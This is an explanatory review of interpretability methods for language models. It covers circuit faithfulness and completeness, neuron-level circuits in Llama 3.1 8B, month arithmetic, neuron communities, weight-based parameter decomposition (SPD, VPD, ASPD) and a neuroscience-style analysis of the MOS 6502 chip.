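To compare circuits made of different nodes, researchers measure how much of a behaviour each one accounts for. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two scores from earlier work. Let m measure the behaviour, for instance as the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and C̄ all the nodes outside it. Ablating a node means fixing it at its average over the dataset, and ∅ means that every node is ablated. With m averaged over the test inputs, the scores are:

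Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the result when only the circuit works normally, and m(C̄) is the result when only the rest of the network does. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

An invented network with three neurons shows why both scores are necessary. Each neuron is 1 when the subject of a sentence is singular and −1 when it is plural, and the dataset has equal numbers of each, so every average is 0. For a singular subject,

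m = 4 × clip(a + b) − c

where clip keeps the sum between −1 and 1. Plural subjects give the same values of m with the signs reversed throughout. The whole network gives 4 − 1 = 3, and with every neuron ablated it gives 0.

| Circuit | m(C) | Faithfulness | m(C̄) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 1 |
| a, b | 4 | 1.33 | −1 | −0.33 |
| a, b, c | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron a alone can produce the correct verb, but ablating it changes nothing because b has the same effect. Measuring completeness reveals this redundancy. A faithfulness above 1 shows that the first two circuits omit a neuron that works against the correct verb, namely c.

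The scores also depend on the dataset. If it contained only singular subjects, every average would be 1, ablation would have no effect, and both formulas would divide by zero. Ablating to the average removes only what varies between inputs, so a neuron that signals "a verb comes next" in every sentence would stay out of the circuit even if the model needed it. Faithfulness in this sense compares only outputs, so a high score does not show that an account matches the steps the network carries out.

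### Neurons before and after the down-projection

Arora and colleagues used these scores to ask whether circuits need learned units such as SAE latents. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with four sentence templates. In the simplest, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In a harder one, it should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the verb. For each template, they used 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

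An MLP block ends with the down-projection, in which the matrix W₂ turns the neurons' activations into the block's output. Earlier comparisons with SAE latents used the coordinates of this output. Arora and colleagues also tested the neurons, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller than the output coordinates did for similar scores.

Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better than the block's output coordinates because neurons form a privileged basis and the output coordinates do not. Suppose only one neuron matters for a behaviour, and its column in W₂ is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The circuit needs one node before the down-projection, which then spreads the neuron's effect over four coordinates that also contain contributions from other neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, a column of W₂ has 4,096 entries.

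The method for choosing the nodes also mattered. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's importance from gradients, which give the effect of a very small change in its activation. A common method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on the changed sentence to its value on the original, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies that average by the difference between the two values. When Arora and colleagues selected nodes this way, circuits built from neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits built from SAE latents.

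The gap closed when they switched to relevance patching (RelP), which treats parts of each nonlinear function as constants. Llama's MLP blocks use the function x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. When x is 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. RelP holds σ(x) at 0.88, so it credits the input with 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, the function's actual output. The true gradient is 1.09, which would credit the input with 2.18. Integrated gradients can reduce such errors by averaging, but took ten backward passes in these experiments, while RelP took one. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They used RelP only to choose the neurons and calculated the scores from ablations in the original model.

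These results undermine the earlier evidence that neurons make poor nodes. Much of the apparent advantage of SAE latents came from comparing them with the wrong coordinates, and most of the rest came from the attribution method. But the experiments don't show that neurons are better than latents in general. Agreement is a simple behaviour, the SAEs for Llama came from one published collection, and neither score measures whether people can understand a node. Arora and colleagues also left the attention heads running when they tested neurons, so 200 neurons are not a complete account of how the model chooses a verb.

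The edges were much less sparse than the nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of 80 per cent, which is too many to read in a diagram. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues address this by training new models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This gives clearer circuits, but only in models built for the purpose.

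Arora and colleagues also tried to reproduce a well-known attribution graph without using transcoders. Researchers at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, RelP selected 257 neurons for a similar question. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

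The interventions are good evidence that these neurons carry the intermediate steps. But the diagram is less complete than it looks. The researchers chose its 23 neurons partly because they were easy to describe, and it doesn't show what the other 234 contribute.

### Adding months as numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not move round the circle in which language models arrange the months, though that would be a natural method.

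They first looked for the step that combines the two inputs. For each task, they learned a small subspace of the residual stream that carried one piece of information, such as the starting month. They then copied its contents from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed as expected. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, replacing the starting month had the expected effect almost every time. Just after the block, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, while copying the result began to change the answer as expected. The same happened with weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, so the block seems to combine the two inputs in all four tasks.

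To find out what the block computes, Feucht and colleagues copied its result from one task to another. When they copied the result for "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September but produced different numbers when copied, so the model had not yet converted them to months. The model gave the predicted number in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting unexplained variants such as 114 for 14. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but the copied result was often the correct sum, 30, so the mistake must have come later, when the model converted the sum to a month.

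The addition does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. On the circle with period 10, the number 14 lies four tenths of the way round, as do 4 and 24. On the circle with period 2, all even numbers lie at the same point. Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18. These 28 neurons fall into groups that each compute the sum for one period. To change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours using these circles, the researchers had to make the changes ten times stronger than the natural values, which suggests that the circles alone don't fully control the later layers.

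This account uses both neurons and planes as parts. The neurons do the addition, but the neurons in each group share the circle they write to, and the researchers selected neurons by how closely their output weights aligned with subspaces the researchers had already learned. The account also shows that it is risky to infer a computation from the shape of a representation. A circle of months exists at the month token, but at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, one appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

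### Finding groups of neurons without choosing a task

Feucht and Arora each began with a task that people had named. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, began with the neurons and looked for groups that repeatedly work together. They ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and scored each neuron's importance for the model's most likely next token:

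score = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of that token. For each prompt they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They connected pairs of neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict. If two neurons each appear in one prompt out of a thousand, they should appear together by chance in about 10 prompts out of ten million, so 200 joint appearances would suggest a real connection. A standard algorithm divided the graph into "communities" of at most 128 closely connected neurons.

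Appearing together does not show that neurons produce anything together, so Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They measured how much an ablation changed the model's predictions by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same:

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is a token's original probability, q is its probability after the ablation, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the model was originally certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to 82 per cent, and 0.7 means that it fell to 50 per cent. A community passed if ablating it gave at least 0.7 and keeping it while ablating the other neurons in the same layers gave at most 0.2. Ablating those layers without keeping the community also had to give at least 0.7, since otherwise any group would seem sufficient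 in layers that hardly mattered. In both tests that ablated the rest of a layer, they kept a few neurons that are important for so many prompts that they called them "always on".

One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel sound after "an". The original model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but ablating these neurons changes its top choice to "crucial".

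| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all neurons except four "always on" ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six and the four "always on" ones | 0.053 |

The result in the last row is striking because the six layers contain 86,016 neurons. But it applies only to those layers, since the attention heads and the neurons in the other 26 layers were still working.

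The six neurons largely duplicate one another. On prompts where the community passed the tests, keeping only its strongest neuron and the "always on" neurons lowered the average KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Yet removing that strongest neuron from the full community had almost no effect, because the other five compensated. An experimenter who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. By contrast, in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

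The method found thousands of communities, but they account for a small part of what the model does. A community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of the test prompts. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the same community had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3 per cent for twelve. In a smaller experiment, the real communities covered nearly 10 per cent of prompts and communities with shuffled neurons covered about 3 per cent, so roughly a third of the one-layer coverage could arise without the right grouping.

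A language model sorted many of the communities by function. Of these, 42 per cent completed common phrases such as "each other", another 20 per cent suppressed a particular word, and less than 4 per cent did retrieval or computation. Small groups of neurons may mainly handle frequent, exact tasks such as completing phrases, though these are also the easiest tasks for the method to find. Shilov and colleagues examined only the last token position, and each division of the graph put a neuron in just one community. The prompts that no community explained are therefore only weak evidence that the model under study handles them in some other way.

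Two other 2026 publications make a more general case for neurons. According to Shilov and colleagues, Nick Cammarata's *Neural networks are already clean* proposes that much apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization across related patterns", which would mean that many of the things a neuron responds to are related. Shilov and colleagues also report that Curt Tigges and colleagues, in *Neurons as an interpretable basis*, found sparse computation in the neurons of a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote short descriptions that predict when a neuron will be strongly active. Such a description can still be wrong about the neuron's weaker responses.

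Most of this work comes wholly or partly from one company, Goodfire, although Arora and colleagues reached similar conclusions elsewhere. Even Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, does not expect neurons to be enough. He predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will need other tools for the residual stream and attention, including methods that decompose the weights.

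### Circuits that change from one example to the next

An account of how a model adds numbers should apply to most sums and less well to trivia questions. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, tested circuits for both properties, which they call consistency and specificity. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10 per cent of nodes as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was every node that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

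They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that also belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated a task's own circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. They did this with RelP and EAP-IG, a form of integrated gradients.

| Nodes | Method | Median consistency | Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit |
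|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent largely because every task used the same ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits of all six tasks shared 17 nodes, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani found that even addition and science questions share many nodes, so an overlap may only mean that the model needs those nodes for almost every task. This complicates the use of overlap as evidence that two tasks share an algorithm, including the overlap found by Jack Merullo and colleagues, in which 78 per cent of the heads in one GPT-2 Medium circuit also served a second task.

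The low consistency of neurons may be compatible with the small, reusable groups that Arora, Feucht and Shilov found, because the measurements differ. These models have between about 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so a circuit made of the top 10 per cent contains at least 22,900. Even if the same 200 neurons recurred in every example, they would make up less than 1 per cent of each circuit. Li and Subramani found that neurons were much less consistent than heads and MLP blocks at every circuit size they tried, but their smallest circuits contained more than 2,000 neurons. They also found that ablating the few neurons that recurred usually hurt performance on the task. A task may therefore depend on a small common group of neurons and many others that vary from example to example.

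In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

In some cases, the choice of attribution method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks found by EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23 per cent of their combined nodes, while the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. An investigator who reports "the circuit" for a task without naming the method therefore leaves out much of what determined it.

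### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

An exhaustive search would avoid relying on estimates of importance, but it is feasible only for the smallest networks. Thirty candidate nodes can form about a billion circuits, and 200 can form about 10⁶⁰. Testing nodes one at a time takes much less computation but can mislead when nodes duplicate each other. In the three-neuron example, whichever of a and b is ablated first, the other then looks essential.

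A better algorithm can't always avoid this computation. In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed many versions of the circuit search in multi-layer perceptrons, including the search for a smallest circuit that preserves the network's output. They proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, many of these problems have no efficient solution that works for every network, and that even approximate solutions are often infeasible. Some less demanding searches are feasible. The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to search. Still, the proofs are a reason to read results such as the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement as showing that a circuit of that size exists, not that it is the smallest.

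### Different settings for the same rhythm

In some small biological circuits, physiologists already know the nodes and most of the edges. The pyloric circuit of crabs and lobsters contains a few cell types that fire in a fixed order and drive rhythmic movements of part of the stomach. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the synaptic strengths and the cells' electrical properties. They found that versions with very different settings could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms.

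For example, suppose one cell's effect on another equals the strength of the synapse times the sensitivity of the receiving cell. A strength of 2 and a sensitivity of 3 give an effect of 6, and so do a strength of 6 and a sensitivity of 1. An experimenter who measured only the synapses in two such animals would think their circuits worked differently. Averaging the two animals' values would also mislead, because the average strength of 4 and the average sensitivity of 2 give an effect of 8, which neither animal has.

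The simulations show that a normal rhythm does not require one particular set of values, though they do not show how much real animals vary. The cells can fire in the same order in every animal even if each synaptic strength varies from animal to animal.

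## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

The simulated stomach circuits differed in their synaptic strengths, which correspond to a network's weights. A 768 by 768 weight matrix has more than half a million entries and no obvious parts. Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for parts by splitting the weights themselves into simpler pieces.

One reason to decompose the weights is that activations are the results of a computation. A vector in the residual stream may show that a text mentions a princess, but weights and nonlinear functions produced that vector, and later weights will use it to predict "her". Describing the activations shows what the network represents at each step, but not how it gets from one step to the next.

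Transcoders do cover those steps, but they replace the original MLP block with a substitute. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the substitute is much wider and often uses different nonlinear functions, so it can carry out computations that the block could not. It may match the block's outputs on the training texts but compute them differently, as the formula 4a + 2b does for the small layer with a ReLU. An engineer also can't tell from the substitute which of the original weights to change.

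The argument also assumes that a network doesn't use all its weights on every input. Weights have no effect if they read a direction in which the current activations are zero, or if they feed a ReLU whose input stays negative. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network in which one mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue. Its weights may span several layers, but together they form one direction in the space of all the network's weights. Removing that component should change the output only when the network uses the fact. If real networks aren't made up of mechanisms that are each used on only some inputs, the method has no such components to find.

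### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

In recent versions, each piece is a rank-one matrix, which consists of two vectors, v and u. Given an activation vector x, the piece computes the dot product v · x and outputs that multiple of u, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. The pieces, called parameter subcomponents, add up to the original matrix:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

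Take a 2×2 matrix W with the rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). It is the sum of two pieces:

| | Reads (v) | Writes (u) | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Piece 2 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| W | | | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |

Whether the network needs piece 2 depends on the input:

| Input | Output of piece 1 | Output of piece 2 | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|
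| (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) |
| (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (2, −2) | (6, 0) |
| (−2, 0) | (−4, −2) | (−2, 2) | (−6, 0) |

For the input (1, 1), removing piece 2 changes nothing. For (2, 0), removing it changes the output from (6, 0) to (4, 2).

W could also be split into one piece containing its first row and another containing its second. But then the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) would each need both pieces, while in the split above each needs only one. The inputs a network receives can therefore favour one exact decomposition over another.

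A separate network, the causal importance function, learns to estimate which pieces matter for each input. It gives each piece a value g between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 must stay, while a piece with g = 0 should be removable, wholly or in part. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can take any value from 0 to 1, and runs the network with the altered weights. Training penalises changes in the network's final output, and it also penalises high values of g, so the function learns to mark as few pieces as possible as important.

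Removing the unmarked pieces in any combination is a stricter test than removing them all together. Suppose a ReLU follows W and the input is (−2, 0). W outputs (−6, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0). Removing both pieces also gives (0, 0), so a test that removed them together would mark neither as important. But removing only piece 1 leaves (−2, 2), which the ReLU turns into (0, 2), so piece 1 must be marked under the stricter test. Piece 2 can be removed, wholly or partly, because the ReLU discards whatever it adds while piece 1 is present.

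### Four properties of a good decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues want the pieces to have four properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Parameter-faithful | The pieces add up to the network's weights |
| Minimal | As few pieces as possible matter for any one input |
| Mechanistically faithful | The pieces that matter for an input give the right output, whichever of the others are present |
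| Simple | Each piece involves as little computation as possible |

Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single piece. Mechanistic faithfulness is required to rule out lookup tables. Without it, someone could invent a piece for each training text that gives the right output for that text, and mark it as important for that text only. One more piece, never marked as important, could make the pieces sum to the original weights. This decomposition would be parameter-faithful and minimal, but it would contain no information about how the network works. The any-combination test rejects it because turning on the pieces for other texts would spoil the output.

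### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. APD splits a network's weights into pieces that each span the whole network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each piece matters, then trains the k highest-scoring pieces to reproduce the network's output without the others. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, one of which computed more functions than it had neurons.

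*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists several faults in APD. Every piece takes as much memory as the original network. The user has to choose k in advance, and APD succeeded only within a narrow range of settings. It also relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when a piece is removed.

Their stochastic version (SPD), from June 2025, uses rank-one pieces. For a 768-by-768 matrix, each piece takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. The causal importance function replaces both k and the gradient estimates, and SPD tests the unmarked pieces by choosing r at random. It succeeded on the same toy networks and on two harder ones where APD had failed. But a mechanism may need several rank-one pieces or extend over several layers, and someone then has to work out which pieces belong together. The researchers already knew this grouping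 for the toy networks.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, gave the causal importance function access to other positions in the text, since the same word can matter in one place and not in another. They recovered the expected two steps in a toy transformer that finds an earlier marker and copies the token after it. They also decomposed GPT-2 Small, but on only two sentences, about the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP block made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one man and hardly affected its answer for the other. With so few sentences, pieces that the model doesn't need can learn computations that the original model never performed. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith replaced only some of the layers at a time during training.

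Random masks can also miss harmful combinations. If an output changed only when twenty particular pieces were all more than half removed, random values of r would produce that combination about once in a million tries. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the most damaging mask. It starts from initial values of r and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that increases the error.

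VPD also fixes a flaw in how SPD measures simplicity. Two unrelated mechanisms that operate on different inputs can add up to a single rank-one matrix, and SPD's objective does not favor separating them. VPD adds a penalty that grows as n log₂(1 + n) for a piece that matters at n positions in a batch of text. The penalty is 25.4 for a merged piece that matters at 8 positions, but 18.6 in total for two separate pieces that matter at 4 positions each.

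### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, then applied VPD to it. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, 205 mattered at any one position.

To measure how well the pieces reproduce the model, they compared the loss of the reconstruction with that of the original on new text. They also estimated how much of the original training compute would be needed to train a model as good as the reconstruction.

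| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces masked at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces do not quite add up to the original weights, so VPD keeps the difference as an extra part. The model should work without this part, and the table omits it.

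The adversarial test gives worse results. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging mask, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD should be more robust than this, but they don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can combine many tiny, accidental effects that never matter in practice. They aren't sure how much robustness is enough.

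VPD raised the loss less than transcoders that replaced all four MLP blocks, for a given number of active parts and under three ways of counting them. Some of this advantage came from the training objective, since VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to match each block's output. When both methods had the same objective, VPD's lead disappeared, although VPD still did better when the test differed from the training objective.

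The pieces were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents. In the intruder test, a language model has to pick out the one text that does not activate a piece from several that do. VPD matched transcoders trained block by block and beat those trained on the final output, but only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

Feature splitting seems to be much less of a problem for VPD than for transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the latents available to them. The any-combination test can explain why VPD's count stayed stable. Suppose three narrow pieces replace a broad one, and each gives an output of 1 on its own kind of input. If the inputs are similar, the other two pieces might contribute 0.8 each, so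 turning them on would raise the output to 2.6, failing the test. The stable count is good evidence against splitting, but it does not show that another training run would find the same pieces.

### Attention across several heads

An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. Splitting the query and key matrices into pieces also splits the attention score, which (leaving out the adjustment for distance) becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

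score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · x′)

Here x and x′ are the vectors at the current and earlier positions, v_q and u_q belong to a query piece, and v_k and u_k belong to a key piece. Each head uses only its own coordinates of u_q and u_k, so one pair of pieces can act in several heads at once.

One head in the model's second layer gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a "previous token head". But other heads in the layer do the same thing to a lesser extent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, both of which matter at more than 96 per cent of positions. This pair is a better unit for describing the behaviour than the head. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating other query pieces had no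 visible effect.

Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and works with key pieces that respond to "it" and "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems", mainly in two attention heads. They can also wrongly match a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six pieces or 150

The adversarial test can also show that a circuit is too small. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest pieces that could produce "her" after "The princess lost" with all the others absent, and found six. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and others respond to the verb "lost". These six alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model.

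An adversarial choice of masks for the pieces outside the six-piece circuit reduced the probability of the word to less than 0.0005. When the search for a circuit included adversarial masks, the search kept 150 pieces, and the adversary could lower the probability only to 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they omit most of the computation that suppresses other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think that many published circuits have the same fault, because researchers did not look for damaging combinations of the parts they left out.

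### Editing a model by hand

Each piece has a read vector, which determines when it acts, and a write vector, which determines its effect, so an engineer can change the effect without changing when the piece acts. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its write vector with one that raises the probability of the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

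They compared this with a LoRA, a small addition to the same matrix, learned from examples through ordinary training. A LoRA trained on 947 examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the hand edit. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers also chose a task for which the model has a few dedicated pieces. The edit therefore confirms what this piece does, but is weak evidence that weight pieces make editing easier in general.

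### Larger models and the link to activations

A model with four layers is tiny by current standards, and VPD takes a lot of compute even at that size. The causal importance function is itself a transformer, and its published dimensions imply about 400 million weights in its eight layers alone, six times as many as in the whole language model.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, published in September, argue that VPD has trouble in deeper models partly because it learns from the final output, which is many layers away from the matrix under study. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), works at the matrix itself and pairs each rank-one piece with one latent of a sparse autoencoder. When the latent is active the piece is on, and otherwise it is off. Training requires the latents to rebuild the residual stream and the pieces to rebuild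 the matrix's output:

ŷ = Σ g(v · x)u

where g is now either 0 or 1. A transcoder is a special case in which the vector that decides whether a piece is on is also the one it reads with.

Cao and colleagues tried the methods on one matrix from each of three models. The table shows scores on the intruder test, where guessing gives 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
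| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

ASPD also allowed more precise edits. In Qwen3 8B, removing the ASPD pieces linked to one feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, while removing the VPD pieces linked to a feature was no more selective than random removal. A competitor ran these tests of VPD on single matrices, with an average of 32 active pieces, so they do not show how well a carefully tuned decomposition of a whole large model would do.

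Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and found pieces that match known steps in the circuit for "Mary and John". Removing one query piece and one key piece from a head that helps suppress the repeated name greatly weakened that head's usual attention pattern.

However, ASPD achieves this by giving up two of the four properties. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original weights or pass the any-combination test. Cao and colleagues left out both requirements because including them had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. But those scores measure whether a piece has a coherent meaning and a selective effect, not whether it computes as the network does. The objection to transcoders, that a substitute can give the right output through a different computation, therefore applies to ASPD too.

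### Simplicity and separable mechanisms

VPD keeps all four requirements as training goals, but what it finds depends on how it measures simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled measure. They want a short description of the computation, but their penalties only shorten the list of weights that matter for each input. A mechanism that works on a plane, such as the circle of months, needs at least two rank-one pieces. An algorithm can group pieces that tend to matter together, but the grouping depends on a setting the researchers did not tune carefully. A list of pieces also leaves out how they interact at each nonlinear function, where one piece's effect can depend on many others.

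Large networks may not contain separable mechanisms at all. Braun and colleagues hedge on whether they do, and Bushnaq and colleagues accept that, outside toy networks, the existence of such mechanisms is a philosophical assumption. In the model Bushnaq and colleagues studied, only about 2 per cent of the pieces in use matter at a given position, which suggests that different pieces do different jobs. But keeping only those pieces makes the model about as good as one trained with 12 per cent of the compute. The results so far fit both the view that the rest of the computation is spread thinly over many weights and the view that better training would find better pieces.

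Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the nearly yes-or-no judgement of importance with a sliding scale. A short description would include only the pieces with the largest effects, and longer ones would add pieces with smaller effects, up to a description that matched the model completely. The number of pieces would then depend on how accurate the investigator wanted the description to be.

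## Testing the methods on systems already understood

Nobody knows the correct decomposition of a trained language model, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Researchers can instead test the method on a system whose organisation they already know and check whether the result is right. Braun and Bushnaq did this on a small scale with the toy networks on which they developed weight decomposition, and neuroscientists have done it with a computer chip.

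### Three games on a simulated chip

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip ran an Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed the bare silicon through a microscope and worked out the wiring, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they recorded ten seconds of each game as it started up.

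They then applied the standard analyses of neuroscience and compared the results with what engineers know.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Several types of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Lesions (damage to one transistor at a time) | Some transistors matter for only one game | They perform simple operations that other programs can use |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the five published examples directly controls brightness |
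| Correlations | Weak between most pairs, but strong across 64 transistors together | The interactions between transistors are simple |
| Field potentials (summed activity of a region) | Each region has its own rhythms, much as in a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Prediction of one region's activity from another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results) does not affect the other registers | It does affect them |
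| Dimensionality reduction | Some components follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals exist, but they do not explain how the chip processes an instruction |

Jonas and Kording lesioned the chip by fixing each transistor in its "on" state and checking whether it still drew the first frame of each of three games. Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. An experimenter who knew nothing about chips might call some of the transistors in the last group "Donkey Kong transistors".

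An adder shows why it would be wrong to name a transistor after the only game that its lesion stops. Suppose a transistor carries a 1 from the eights column of a binary sum to the sixteens column, and a lesion fixes this carry at 0. The sum 9 + 4, which doesn't need the carry, still gives 13, but 9 + 7 gives 0 instead of 16. If only Donkey Kong needs the carry before its first frame, the lesion stops only Donkey Kong, but any other program will also fail if it adds 9 and 7. The lesion correctly shows that the game needs the transistor, but the transistor's function is to carry a digit.

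The tuning curves have a similar problem. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared the rate of spikes with the brightness of the pixel just drawn. They suspect that the apparent tuning arose because both brightness and transistor activity changed from one stage of the game to the next. Dimensionality reduction came closer to identifying a real part of the chip, but they recognised the clock only by comparing the six components with a list of 25 known signals, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

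### Whether the chip was a fair test

Jonas and Kording argue that most of the differences between a brain and a chip should make the chip easier to analyse. A brain is a product of evolution, and its cells are noisy and varied, work in parallel, and each have thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. The chip has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer modules, and an experimenter can record or change anything in it.

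This reply is only partly convincing, because a system can be simpler than a brain and still suit a particular method less well. For instance, averaging the activity of a region makes more sense where neighbouring cells do similar things, as they do in parts of the visual cortex. The results show that these analyses can produce familiar-looking findings in a system where the findings mean little, but not how often this happens in brains.

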